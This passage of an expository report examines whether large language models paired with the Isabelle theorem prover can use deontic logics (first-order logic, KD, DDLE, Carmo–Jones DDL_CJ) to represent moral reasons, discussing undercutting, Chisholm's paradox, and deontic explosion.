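# Whether large language models can use deontic logic to reason about moral reasons

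## The question and the terms it needs

Deontic logic is the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians developed it to work out what follows from sentences like "you must return the car" or "you may keep it until noon". People used to translate such sentences into symbols themselves. A large language model can now do this, and a separate program called a theorem prover can check whether the conclusion follows.

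Suppose a high fever has left a patient severely confused, and the patient refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. If the doctor ought to treat the patient anyway, how could a machine prove it?

The case comes from *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, in which Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) gave it to a language model working with a theorem prover. In plain English, the argument starts from the principle that one should respect people's autonomy, so a refusal would normally be a reason not to treat. Promoting wellbeing is good, so the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat. But this patient was not mentally competent when refusing, so the refusal does not express an autonomous decision. Only the reason to treat remains. Farjami and colleagues want to know what explains this verdict, and take no position on whether it is morally right.

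The word "reason" occurs in three of those four steps, and none of the four logics they tested has a symbol for it.

### Reasons and what one ought to do

In this report, a moral reason is a fact that counts for or against an action and that other facts can outweigh or cancel. Philosophers call such reasons "pro tanto" or, following W. D. Ross, "prima facie". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to.

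An all-things-considered obligation is what you ought to do given all the relevant reasons. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, you ought not to tell the joke. If neither outweighs the other, you may tell it but are not obligated to.

Kiesewetter, in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, calls it a natural and widely shared view that you ought to do something if and only if your reasons for doing it together outweigh any competing set of reasons. Snedegar (2019), in *Competing Reasons*, imagines two buttons that each win you $100, but the second also gives you a painful shock. Your reason for pressing either button is the same $100, so if we weigh only reasons *for* the options, nothing requires you to press the first one, which is absurd. The theory must also include reasons *against*, and Snedegar argues that these are not just reasons for some alternative. The doctor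 has only two options, to treat or not to treat, so in that case a reason against treating is much the same as a reason for not treating.

Being outweighed is only one way a reason can lose. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, describe someone who has arranged to meet Emma for lunch and, on the way, finds a friend, Max, drowning in a canal. This person should clearly rescue Max. The arrangement with Emma still counts for something, but the drowning outweighs it.

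Compare a promise to buy somebody lunch. Normally the promise is a reason to buy the lunch. If the other person extracted it by threats, however, then on Snedegar's account it is plausibly no reason at all. The threats do not sit on the other side of the scales, since they need not be a reason *against* buying lunch. They break the link between the promise and the act. This is an undercut: a fact that stops another fact from counting as a reason, without being a reason for the opposite action. (Snedegar adds that an undercut can be partial, leaving a reason weakened but alive. A mildly confused patient might be a case of that kind.)

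The patient's confusion works like the threats. It prevents the refusal from counting as it normally would, but is not itself a reason to give the drug. The doctor's obligation to treat also depends on the treatment's benefit. If the treatment were useless, undercutting the refusal would leave no reason for or against giving it.

The importance of this distinction is easy to miss because outweighing and undercutting often lead to the same verdict. Suppose a second patient is fully competent, and the doctor overrides their refusal because a life is at stake. The doctor treats both patients, but only the second patient's refusal is still a reason against treatment. A proof that correctly concludes "treat" may therefore still rest on the wrong reasoning.

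### What the symbols stand for

Deontic logic has three basic operators, which are symbols that attach to a sentence to make a new one. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), you have promised to return a friend's electric car by noon.

- O A reads "A is obligatory". You must return the car by noon.
- P A reads "A is permitted". You may return it with a full battery.
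- F A reads "A is forbidden". You must not keep it past noon.

The obligation operator is enough to define the others. An act is forbidden if there is an obligation to refrain from it, and permitted if there isn't. Some deontic logics also have a conditional form, O(A/F), which reads "given F, A is obligatory". Here F stands for a fact, not for "forbidden".

The encyclopedia's list of other notions that deontic logicians care about includes blame, praise, responsibility and acts beyond the call of duty, but not reasons. Nair and Horty make the broader complaint that the ordinary concept of a reason plays no part in standard logic or decision theory. Specialised logics of reasons do exist. John Pollock built one, and Horty built another on top of default logic, a system for drawing conclusions that later information can overturn. The open question is whether a language model can reason about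 moral reasons using a deontic logic that has no concept of a reason.

That would mean using the logic outside its intended interpretation, the subject matter its designers meant the operators to describe. A formal system consists of symbols and rules for rearranging them, and the rules work the same way whatever the symbols mean. The standard example is the box of modal logic, □, for which the introductory notes *Why Modal Logic?* list four readings: "necessarily", "always", "it is known" and "obligatory". The standard systems keep this rule for both necessity and obligation: from □(if A then B) and □A, infer □B.

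Other principles hold on one reading of the box but not on another. The principle "if □A, then A" is hard to dispute when □ means "it is necessary that", since whatever must be the case is the case. But it is false when □ means "it ought to be that", because people often break their obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* uses this principle to distinguish logics of necessity from related logics.

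Suppose someone reasons about debts using a logic of necessity that includes the principle that whatever is necessary is true. From "the borrower ought to repay the loan", they can prove that the borrower repays it. Every step follows the rules of the logic, but the principle doesn't hold for obligations, because people don't always do what they ought to do.

Unintended readings can be useful, and deontic logic itself owes a good deal to one. Scholars in the Islamic world had noticed by the tenth century that obligation behaves rather like necessity, and permission rather like possibility. In 1951 Georg Henrik von Wright, the central figure in modern deontic logic, drew on the modal logic of his day. Logicians kept the principles that remained true on the new reading and dropped or weakened those that did not. It seems fair to test any further reading the same way, by checking whether the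 principles a proof relies on stay true when the symbols change meaning.

A language model that writes O(treat/benefit) to express "the benefit is a reason to treat" gives the obligation operator a new reading of this sort. Farjami and colleagues conclude that their model can, at least in some cases, "push the logic beyond its preferred interpretative domain", but whether the reading passes the test is a separate question.

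### Validity, faithfulness and truth

When a theorem prover accepts a proof, it shows that the argument is valid, but not that its conclusion is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every model of the logic in which its premises are true. (A "model" here is one complete way of assigning truth and falsehood to the sentences, not a language model.) Validity concerns only the formulas. The formulas are faithful if they mean exactly what the English sentences mean. Whether the premises are true is a separate question about the world or, in ethics, about what matters morally.

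A short argument is enough to separate the three:

1. Every patient on the ward has a fever.
2. Ada is a patient on the ward.
3. Therefore, Ada has a fever.

A faithful translation is ∀x (Ward(x) → Fever(x)), then Ward(ada), then Fever(ada), where ∀x means "for every x". The third formula follows from the first two. If one patient on the ward, Ben, has a normal temperature, the first formula is false and Ada may be well, even though the translation is still faithful and the proof still valid.

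An argument can also be invalid even though its premises are true and accurately translated. Suppose line 1 said only "Some patient on the ward has a fever", and this were true. Its translation would be ∃x (Ward(x) ∧ Fever(x)), where ∃x means "for some x". It would no longer follow that Ada has a fever, because the patient with the fever could be someone else.

Faithfulness can also fail by itself, and this is the hardest failure for a prover to catch. If line 1 stays weakened and the translator renders line 3 as ∃x Fever(x), "somebody has a fever", the prover succeeds immediately. Both premises are true and the proof is valid, but it doesn't establish anything about Ada.

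In practice these failures tend to occur together. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) warn that a premise with the wrong quantifier (a word such as "every" or "some") may be false and still prove a theorem, as with "all animals are mammals". They also guard against contradictory premises, because classical logic allows any conclusion to be derived from them, so a proof can be valid and still give no support to its conclusion.

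A translation can preserve an argument's validity without being faithful to the argument, so checking that valid arguments become provable statements and invalid ones do not is not enough to measure faithfulness. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for the translation of mathematical reasoning, shows this with the extreme case of a translator that turns every valid argument into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1". This translator gets validity right every time, but its formulas contain nothing of the original arguments' content.

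An even stricter standard applies to the proof itself, not just the statements in it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which deals with proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, asks whether a formal proof reflects how the original argument reaches its conclusion. Automated search accepts any proof, which may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem holds. It is not enough in the patient's case, because the point of the explanation is that the confusion undercuts the refusal. A proof that ranked the benefit above a refusal still in force would reach the same verdict by a different moral argument.

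### How a language model and a prover share the work

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one piece of text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. The version relevant here adds an explanation, a set of sentences meant to connect the premise to the hypothesis. The explanation counts as valid if it and the premise together entail the hypothesis. For the patient, the premise gives the facts of the case and the two general principles, the explanation is the four steps, and the hypothesis is "You ought to give this treatment". The language model first translates all of this into formulas, which is called autoformalization. A theorem prover, here mainly the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, then searches for a proof.

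A proof can fail because of a gap that no human reader would notice. Quan and colleagues describe an attempt to prove "People outside" from a sentence about a man and a woman sitting on a park bench. The explanation added only that the two were at the park. The proof failed at the last step because it lacked the premise that people at a park are outside. The prover reports the failed step to the language model, which rewrites the explanation and tries again. This rewriting is called refinement.

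Steering a model here means instructing it through its prompt and the prover's feedback. Farjami and colleagues did not retrain the two models they used, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, both now old. They kept the prompts for parsing sentences the same throughout and adapted the prompts for formulas, proofs and repairs to each logic. The prompt for each logic supplies its symbols and some worked translations. If the model then uses the obligation operator for something other than an obligation, the prompt and the feedback may be partly responsible.

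### Three questions

Can a language model use the obligation operator to express a moral reason? Putting the right symbol in the right place is not enough, because a reason can be outweighed or undercut, and a formula that represents one should allow for both.

If the model can do this, the next question is whether the theorems of the logic do part of the explaining. Farjami and colleagues think they do, and describe the tedious work of spelling out how reasons bear on obligations as "partially outsourced to the theorems of the logic". Alternatively, the model might supply the missing link itself as an extra premise, and the prover would only confirm that the model's conclusion follows. A table of results would show success in both cases.

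When a proof is missing, the cause might be bad moral reasoning by the model, but it might equally be a clumsy translation, a logic without the right symbols, or an unstated premise like the one in the park-bench example. These causes call for different remedies, and we would learn much about how well the model handles moral reasons only if the cause were bad moral reasoning.

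## Four logics and what each can prove

If a logic's theorems are part of the explanation, the choice of logic matters, because the same translated sentences can contradict each other in one logic and lead to a sensible verdict in another. Farjami and colleagues tested four logics: FOL, KD, DDLE and DDL_CJ. For moral reasons, it is especially important whether, in each logic, A is still obligatory given F and G if it is obligatory given F, and whether two obligations can conflict without producing nonsense.

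### First-order logic

First-order logic (FOL) is the logic of "every" and "some". Its language has names, predicates, quantifiers, and words such as "not", "and" and "if". A first-order model consists of a collection of things and, for each predicate, a list of the things it is true of.

FOL has no operator for obligation, so a translator has to make up a predicate, such as Obligatory(submit), which has no special meaning in the logic. In an example from Farjami and colleagues, you are obliged to submit an assignment, and it should follow that you are permitted to submit it. FOL can't prove this until someone adds the premise ∀x (Obligatory(x) → Permitted(x)). Farjami and colleagues call a principle logic-external if it has to be added in this way, and logic-internal if the logic itself can prove it.

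In this logic, an ordinary "if" sentence still holds when conditions are added, so F → Obligatory(treat) implies (F ∧ G) → Obligatory(treat) for any G. Obligatory(treat) and Obligatory(withhold) don't contradict each other, because they are unrelated sentences until a further premise connects them.

### KD: what holds in every ideal world

KD, also called standard deontic logic, adds the operator O to a logic of whole sentences. Its models contain possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A relation R links each world w to the worlds that are ideal by the standards in force at w.

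- O A is true at w if and only if A is true at every world v with wRv.
- P A is short for ¬O¬A, so it is true at w if and only if A is true at some such v.

KD requires R to be serial, meaning that every world has at least one ideal world linked to it. This yields axiom D, O A → P A, because if A is true in all the ideal worlds, and there is at least one, then A is true in some ideal world. The assignment example therefore needs no added premise. A world need not be one of its own ideal worlds, so O A doesn't imply A.

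Two more theorems follow directly from the truth condition for O:

- **Closure under consequence:** if B follows logically from A, then O A implies O B.
- **Agglomeration:** O A and O B together imply O(A ∧ B).

KD rules out conflicting obligations. If OA and O¬A were both true, A would have to be both true and false in some ideal world. Someone who has made two incompatible promises and takes both to be binding can't describe the situation in KD without contradiction.

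Closure leads to Ross's paradox. *Deontic modality based on preference* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2014) gives a version in which you ought to contribute to the Red Cross. From this, KD proves that you ought to contribute to the Red Cross or pinch the cat. The proof is correct, since in every world where you contribute, you do at least one of the two. But pinching the cat seems to meet no moral requirement.

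Free choice permission poses the opposite problem, because people ordinarily accept an inference that KD lacks. "You may have tea or coffee" normally means that you may have either one. In KD, P(A ∨ B) requires only that A or B be true in at least one ideal world, so it can hold even if no ideal world includes coffee. Adding the missing inference as an axiom would be much worse, because P A already implies P(A ∨ B) for any B. Permission to have tea would then imply permission to do anything else, including burning down the café.

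KD also has no operator for conditional obligation. A translator can write "given F, A is obligatory" as O(F → A) or as F → O A, but Osherson and Weinstein reject both. The first is equivalent to O(¬A → ¬F), so "if life expectancy rises, Social Security revenues ought to rise" would imply "if revenues don't rise, life expectancy ought not to rise." The second makes it a logical truth that either going to baseball games obliges you to support the Red Sox or not going does.

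Both versions also continue to hold when any condition is added, as in FOL. If a promise obliges you to buy lunch, a promise made under threat does too, unless the translator writes the exception into the rule.

Roderick Chisholm's puzzle of 1963 shows how much depends on these choices. It concerns a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is one that applies because somebody has failed in another:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
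2. If he does go, he ought to tell them to expect him.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them to expect him.
4. He doesn't go.

In English, these sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) reports machine-checked results for the four natural KD translations. Here g means "Jones goes" and t means "Jones tells them". All four translations render the first sentence as O g and the last as ¬g.

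| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The sentences contradict each other |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → O t | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → O t | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from 1, and 2 from 4 |

Jones ought to go, and he ought to tell them if he goes, so he ought to tell them. But he ought not to tell them if he doesn't go, and he doesn't go, so he ought not to tell them. These two conclusions contradict each other in KD, which does not allow conflicting obligations.

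### DDLE: what holds in the best worlds

DDLE is Lennart Åqvist's conditional deontic logic E. It replaces KD's single set of ideal worlds with a ranking of worlds by how good they are. It has a built-in operator for conditional obligation, as well as □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly".

O(A/F) is true if and only if A is true in all the best worlds in which F is true. An unconditional obligation is written O(A/⊤), where ⊤ stands for any logical truth, so it is true if and only if A is true in all the best worlds overall.

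Chisholm's sentences become O(g/⊤), O(t/g), O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g. They can all be true if the world where Jones goes and tells is ranked highest, the world where he stays at home and says nothing second, and the two others lowest. The sentences are now consistent, and none follows from the others.

However, DDLE doesn't let us infer what Jones ought to do now. He ought not to tell them given that he isn't going, and he isn't going, but it doesn't follow that he ought not to tell them. O(t/⊤) is true, because he tells them in the best world of all. Inferring an obligation to do A from O(A/F) and the fact F is called factual detachment, and it is invalid in DDLE.

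DDLE allows exceptions. Suppose the best worlds in which you promise lunch are worlds without threats, and you buy lunch in all of them. Suppose also that you don't buy lunch in the best worlds in which someone extracted the promise by threats. Then O(lunch/promise) is true and O(lunch/promise ∧ threats) is false. So O(A/F) does not imply O(A/F ∧ G).

The conflicting obligations O(A/F) and O(¬A/F) can both be true only if there is no best F-world, in which case any claim about all the best F-worlds is trivially true. This could happen if the F-worlds got better and better without end. Åqvist's E does not exclude this, although stronger systems in the same family do. Under different conditions, O(A/F) and O(¬A/G) can both be true even if there are best F-worlds and best G-worlds. When F and G both hold, these two formulas alone do not determine whether A or ¬A is obligatory.

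Ross's paradox remains. If you contribute in all the best worlds, then in all of them you contribute or pinch the cat.

### DDL_CJ: what can still be changed

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed their logic for cases like Jones's. They wanted to represent both what he should have done and what he should do now. Each world w therefore comes with two sets of worlds:

- av(w), the actual versions of w, can be thought of as the ways things can still turn out.
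- pv(w), the potential versions of w, includes all of these and may also include ways things could have turned out.

If Jones has missed the last bus, he stays at home in every actual version of his world but goes in some potential versions. The operators □ₐ and ◇ₐ mean "in every actual version" and "in some actual version", and □ₚ and ◇ₚ are the equivalents for potential versions.

Obligations come from a function called ob. It takes a context, which is a set of worlds X, and returns the propositions that are obligatory in that context, each of them also a set of worlds. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, give five conditions on ob. With Carmo and Jones's labels, they are:

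- **5(a)** Nothing impossible is obligatory: ∅ ∉ ob(X).
- **5(b)** Only what happens inside the context matters: if Y ∩ X = Z ∩ X, then Y ∈ ob(X) if and only if Z ∈ ob(X).
- **5(c)** If several propositions are obligatory in X, and all of them can be true together in X, then their conjunction is obligatory in X.
- **5(d)** If Y ⊆ X ⊆ Z and Y ∈ ob(X), then (Z ∖ X) ∪ Y ∈ ob(Z). In the wider context Z, it is obligatory that if X holds, Y does.
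- **5(e)** If Y ⊆ X, Z ∈ ob(X) and Y ∩ Z ≠ ∅, then Z ∈ ob(Y). An obligation carries over to any narrower context in which it can still be met.

Writing ‖A‖ for the set of worlds where A is true, the logic has three kinds of obligation:

- O(A/F), conditional obligation, is true if and only if ‖A‖ ∈ ob(‖F‖).
- Oₐ A, actual obligation, is true at w if and only if ‖A‖ ∈ ob(av(w)) and A is false somewhere in av(w).
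- Oₚ A, primary obligation, is defined in the same way with pv(w).

The last clause for Oₐ means that you have no actual obligation to do what you can't avoid doing. In KD, by contrast, every logical truth is obligatory.

DDL_CJ allows factual detachment, but with conditions. Gabbay and Schlechta (2010), in *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations*, list the axioms Carmo and Jones published in 2002, which include this one:

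O(A/F) ∧ □ₐF ∧ ◇ₐA ∧ ◇ₐ¬A → Oₐ A

We can derive it from the conditions on ob:

1. O(A/F) means that ‖A‖ ∈ ob(‖F‖).
2. □ₐF means that F is true throughout av(w), so av(w) is a narrower context than ‖F‖, or the same one.
3. ◇ₐA means that A is true somewhere in av(w). By 5(e), it follows that ‖A‖ ∈ ob(av(w)).
4. ◇ₐ¬A means that A is false somewhere in av(w). This was the other requirement for an actual obligation, so Oₐ A is true.

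Carmo and Jones's axiom requires F to be settled, not just true, and A to be both possible and avoidable. Replacing each "a" with "p" gives the corresponding axiom for primary obligation. When Farjami and colleagues present their test cases, they describe factual detachment more loosely, as the step from O(A/F) and F to O(A/⊤). A prover can't apply Carmo and Jones's axiom to A and F unless the three extra conditions are among the premises or follow from them.

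The result looks right for Jones. It is settled that he isn't going, but he can still choose whether to telephone, so he has an actual obligation not to say he is coming. He is also violating his primary obligation to go.

Condition 5(e) also allows strengthening, meaning that O(A/F) implies O(A/F ∧ G) whenever A, F and G can be true together. Carmo and Jones include this as an axiom. Strengthening makes exceptions hard to state. If a promise obliges you to buy lunch, a promise made under threat does too, because you can still buy lunch when the promise was made that way.

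Whether DDL_CJ allows conflicting obligations depends on the version. The 2002 axioms include unrestricted agglomeration, so O(A/F) and O(¬A/F) would together create an obligation to do the impossible, which 5(a) forbids. Condition 5(c) as given above follows the 2013 version and applies only to obligations that can be met together. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, suggests a reason to prefer this weaker condition with the example of James, who has proposed to both Alice and Beatrice and been accepted by both, but can't marry both.

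Such conflicts are consistent with all five conditions, as an extreme model shows. In this model, every proposition that is possible in a context is also obligatory in it, so A and ¬A are both obligatory whenever both are possible. DDL_CJ comes closer to this seemingly absurd model than its designers intended.

### Deontic explosion

Suppose you ought to contribute to the Red Cross, and whether you contribute has nothing to do with whether you pinch the cat. All four combinations are possible. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proved that conditions 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) then have a strange consequence:

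1. Contributing is obligatory in the context of all worlds. By 5(e), it is still obligatory in the narrower context "you contribute or you don't pinch the cat".
2. By 5(d), going back to the context of all worlds, it is obligatory that you contribute or pinch the cat.
3. By 5(e), this is still obligatory in the context in which you don't contribute, because you can still meet it by pinching the cat.
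4. In that context "you contribute or pinch the cat" is true in exactly the same worlds as "you pinch the cat". By 5(b), you ought to pinch the cat.

The first two steps reproduce Ross's paradox. In KD the odd conclusion stays a disjunction, but in DDL_CJ anyone who doesn't give to the Red Cross is obligated to pinch the cat. Kjos-Hanssen reasonably calls the general result "patently absurd". The 2026 paper extends it to every context: if A is obligatory given F, then B is obligatory given F and ¬A, for any B that is possible there.

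The explosion affects Chisholm's paradox, the puzzle that DDL_CJ was meant to solve. Benzmüller and colleagues describe the logic as immune to the paradox, and the four sentences don't contradict each other. But because Jones ought to go, the explosion implies that if he doesn't go, he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. Factual detachment turns this into an actual obligation, alongside his actual obligation not to tell them. And if he can stay at home and say nothing, sentence 3 follows from sentence 1, which was one of the faults of the KD translations.

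Two obligations that conflict under the same condition cause a wider problem, because they make unrelated acts obligatory under that condition. Suppose O(A/F) and O(¬A/F) are both true, and B is an unrelated act that is possible given F, both with A and without it. By the 2026 result, B is obligatory given F and ¬A, and also given F and A. Condition 5(d) turns these into two obligations under F alone, "if not A, then B" and "if A, then B". Both can be met together, so 5(c) combines them into O(B/F). The same argument gives O(¬B/F) if B is also avoidable in both cases.

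Strengthening can create such a conflict out of two sensible rules. In the example of Emma and Max, you ought to go to lunch with Emma if you have arranged to, and you ought not to go if Max is drowning. DDL_CJ strengthens both rules to the case in which you have made the arrangement *and* Max is drowning. From the resulting conflict, it follows that you have an obligation to whistle and another not to. So DDL_CJ allows conflicting obligations only in the sense that they don't lead to a formal contradiction. In practice the prover may not derive this explosion, because it needs premises stating that the relevant combinations are possible.

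In *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016), a philosophy term paper dated 1996, Kjos-Hanssen had already argued that 5(e) could clash with the other conditions. Carmo and Jones replied in 2002 that agglomeration should be weaker. Their reply answered the original argument, but the later proof doesn't use agglomeration.

Kjos-Hanssen thinks that 5(d) and 5(e) belong to two different ideas of obligation. Under the first, a proposition is obligatory if it is true in all the ideal worlds of the context, whether or not it is true in others. This fits 5(d), given a further assumption about how ideals change between contexts, but requires a weaker 5(e). Under the second, an obligatory proposition must be true in exactly the ideal worlds of the context. This fits 5(e), again with a further assumption, but makes 5(d) unreasonable. The first idea is close to DDLE, and adopting it seems the more natural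 repair for anyone who accepts closure under consequence.

The 2026 paper also classifies every finite model of Carmo and Jones's original 1997 system, which had unrestricted agglomeration. Some models have no obligations, and others have only trivial ones that nobody could violate. Every other model has a single forbidden world, and the only real obligation is to avoid it. There can't be two ways of violating a duty because the explosion would make each of them obligatory once the duty had failed, agglomeration would require both at once, and 5(a) forbids that.

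Carmo and Jones published a further version, *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). Kjos-Hanssen derives a milder explosion in it from 5(b), 5(e) and a condition called 5(f). Under 5(f), anything obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in their union. Suppose James is taking an exam. If his grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. Within each pair, "A or C" picks out the grade he ought to get, so "A or C" is obligatory in both cases, and 5(f) makes it obligatory across all four grades. Now suppose he doesn't get an A. By 5(e) his grade still ought to be "A or C", so he ought to get a C even though a B is available.

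This revision doesn't affect the experiment, because Farjami and colleagues cite the 2013 logic and its 2018 embedding, whose conditions include the three that produce the stronger explosion.

### Putting a logic into Isabelle

Isabelle/HOL works in higher-order logic (HOL), which extends first-order logic by allowing quantifiers over predicates and functions as well as individual objects. It doesn't have KD or DDL_CJ built in, but the LogiKEy method defines the semantics of other logics inside HOL, so one set of tools can serve many logics. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) did this for standard deontic logic and the Carmo–Jones logic.

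The main idea is to treat a formula as a function from worlds to truth values. "Jones goes" becomes a function that returns "true" for the worlds in which he goes and "false" for the others. These are the central lines of the KD file that Farjami and colleagues used, slightly simplified:

```
τ = (i ⇒ bool)
serial r ≡ ∀x. ∃y. r x y
O φ ≡ λw. ∀v. r w v ⟶ φ v
P φ ≡ ¬(O(¬φ))
⌊φ⌋ ≡ ∀w. φ w
```

Here i is the type of worlds, and τ is the type of formulas. The notation λw introduces a function of w, so the third line uses an ordinary "for every" to define O φ as the function that returns "true" for w when φ is true at every world linked to w. The brackets in the last line mean that a formula is valid, that is, true at every world.

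The file states only that the relation is serial, and from this Isabelle can prove that obligation implies permission. If φ is obligatory at w, it is true at every world linked to w. Because the relation is serial, there is at least one such world, so φ is true at some world linked to w, which is what P φ means. A tool called Sledgehammer searches for proofs like this one, and another, Nitpick, looks for counterexamples.

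For DDL_CJ, the file would declare av, pv and ob as constants and add their conditions as axioms. O(A/F) then means that ob relates F to A. This definition doesn't depend on the current world, so a conditional obligation is true at every world or at none. Benzmüller and colleagues call the embedding "faithful" because they proved that a formula is valid in the Carmo–Jones logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. The proof covers only the translation from one logic to the other, so it doesn't guarantee that the formula matches the English sentence it came from.

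The KD file has no name for the actual world, and its only ready-made way of turning a formula into an axiom is the validity brackets. If a model enters "the patient refuses" as ⌊refuses⌋, it asserts that the patient refuses in every possible world, including the ideal ones. KD then proves that the patient *ought* to refuse.

Doing the same in DDLE or DDL_CJ would make factual detachment trivial. If F is true in every world, then O(A/F) and O(A/⊤) are the same claim, whether or not A is possible or avoidable. DDLE would also lose its exceptions, because if the threats are present in every world, "promise" and "promise ∧ threats" are true in the same worlds, and any obligation under one is an obligation under the other. Stating facts at only one named world avoids both problems.

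## Whether an obligation operator can express a moral reason

Conditional obligation, O(A/F), is the part of the four logics that looks most like a statement about reasons, because it has one place for a fact and another for an act. "Given that you promised, you ought to buy lunch" is close to "your promise is a reason to buy lunch". Farjami and colleagues conclude that the obligation operator can "reconstruct normative notions such as the moral reasons", but whether they are right depends on what "reconstruct" means.

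An obligation operator could express a moral reason by defining it, so that "F is a reason to do A" means "A is obligatory given F". One clear case where only one of these is true would refute the definition.

"Express" could mean *encode*. In that sense, a formula need not mean the same as the English sentence it encodes, as long as it supports the right inferences. A calendar program can store dates as whole numbers, although a date isn't a number, because subtracting one from another gives the right number of days between them. With a good encoding of reasons, one could prove everything that follows from a set of statements about reasons, and nothing else.

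"Express" could also mean *label*. The operator labels a reason in a particular proof if O(A/F) stands where the English explanation has "F is a reason for A" and the proof succeeds. This is much easier to achieve. We can check for it by replacing each such formula with R(A, F), where R is a new symbol with no rules of its own. If the prover still reaches the conclusion, the operator was only a label. If it doesn't, the proof relied on some theorem about obligation, and we have to ask whether that theorem is also true of reasons.

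### The case for O(A/F)

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed duties such as keeping promises, making amends and helping others. Each rests on a fact, such as that you made a promise, that you did some harm or that somebody needs help. Ross called these duties prima facie, meaning that the act would be your duty if nothing else of moral importance counted against it. "Given F, A is obligatory" seems a natural way to write this, where F is the fact and A is the act.

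The notation also ties considerations to verdicts. If a translator writes "F is a reason for A" as a single letter, nothing follows about what anyone ought to do without a further premise. O(A/F) contains the same notion as the verdict, so a theorem might connect the two. Many philosophers expect such a connection. According to Nair and Horty, Roderick Chisholm held that you ought to do something if and only if you have an undefeated reason to do it.

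As a definition, however, O(A/F) fails in both directions. One direction fails because F can be a condition under which an obligation holds without being what makes it hold. Suppose Jones ought to help his neighbours whatever day it is. Then he helps them in all the best worlds in which it is Tuesday, so O(help/Tuesday) is true in DDLE. DDL_CJ derives the same formula by strengthening. But the fact that it is Tuesday is no reason to help anybody. DDLE even proves O(F/F) for every F, because F is true in all the best F-worlds, and the fact that you are lying is surely not a reason to lie.

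In the other direction, some reasons justify an act without requiring it. *Beyond Reasons and Obligations* (Knoks and Streit, 2023) gives the example of a collapsing building with Alice and Bob trapped inside. You can save either of them without being hurt, or save both and lose your legs. Losing your legs is a good enough reason not to save both that nobody could blame you for saving only one. But it doesn't oblige you to keep your legs, since saving both would be admirable.

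The obligation operator O could still encode reasons that require an act when nothing opposes them, which were Ross's main concern. That depends on whether the principles governing O also hold for these reasons.

### Conflicting reasons

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in the Second World War whose brother the Germans had killed. The student had a reason to fight with the Free French and a reason to stay and care for his mother. Some deontic logicians deny that real obligations ever conflict in this way, but even they must accept that reasons do, because, as Nair and Horty point out, a reason can support an outcome "without guaranteeing that outcome".

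The problem is worst in KD. Making each obligation conditional on a fact doesn't avoid it, because F → O(leave) and G → O¬(leave) produce a contradiction when F and G are both true.

DDLE can handle a conflict when different facts support the two sides, but it has trouble when one fact supports both. Suppose a drug would give a dying patient another month of life in severe pain. This fact seems to be both a reason to give the drug and a reason to withhold it. The translator has to split it into two facts, the extra month and the pain, which seems reasonable. DDL_CJ allows both obligations under a single condition, but the deontic explosion can then make unrelated acts obligatory.

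In first-order logic (FOL), a predicate such as ReasonFor(F, A) doesn't obey any of these principles, so a proof can't use them to reach either a wrong conclusion or a correct one.

### Adding a condition

Strengthening takes us from O(A/F) to O(A/F ∧ G). When applied to reasons, this inference is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose two symptoms are each a reason to give a certain drug, because each suggests a different disease that the drug treats. Nair and Horty observe that the two symptoms together might suggest a third disease that the drug doesn't treat, in which case the combination isn't a reason to give the drug.

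Lunch with Emma is different, because Max's drowning outweighs the arrangement without cancelling it.

Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, draw a similar line. A housing rule forbids fences around cottages, but a cottage next to a cliff should have one. Beside a cliff, the prohibition is cancelled completely. If you break a promise to prevent a disaster, however, the promise still holds as a prima facie obligation. A good encoding of reasons should therefore keep O(A/F ∧ G) when G only outweighs F, and drop it when G undercuts F. Neither conditional logic does this:

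| Case | Is F still a reason, given G? | O(A/F ∧ G) in DDLE | O(A/F ∧ G) in DDL_CJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max's drowning outweighs the lunch arrangement | Yes | False | True |
| Threats undercut the promise of lunch | No | False | True |

The DDLE column assumes a ranking of worlds that fits our moral judgments, and the DDL_CJ column assumes that A, F and G can all be true together. In DDLE, the formula expresses only what you ought to do when both facts hold, so a reason that has been outweighed looks the same as one that no longer exists. In DDL_CJ, both reasons remain, even though one of them should not.

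DDLE also has a problem with exceptions. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, illustrates it with John Horty's example that you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. In a logic of best worlds, these two rules imply that you ought not to be served asparagus. Parent calls this inference the "fallacy of the prohibited exception".

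The same argument applies to the two symptoms, s and t. Suppose administering the drug is obligatory given s, and withholding it is obligatory given both s and t.

1. In all the best worlds with s, the patient gets the drug.
2. In all the best worlds with both s and t, the patient doesn't get it.
3. If one of the best s-worlds contained t, it would also be one of the best worlds with both. The patient would then both get the drug and not get it.
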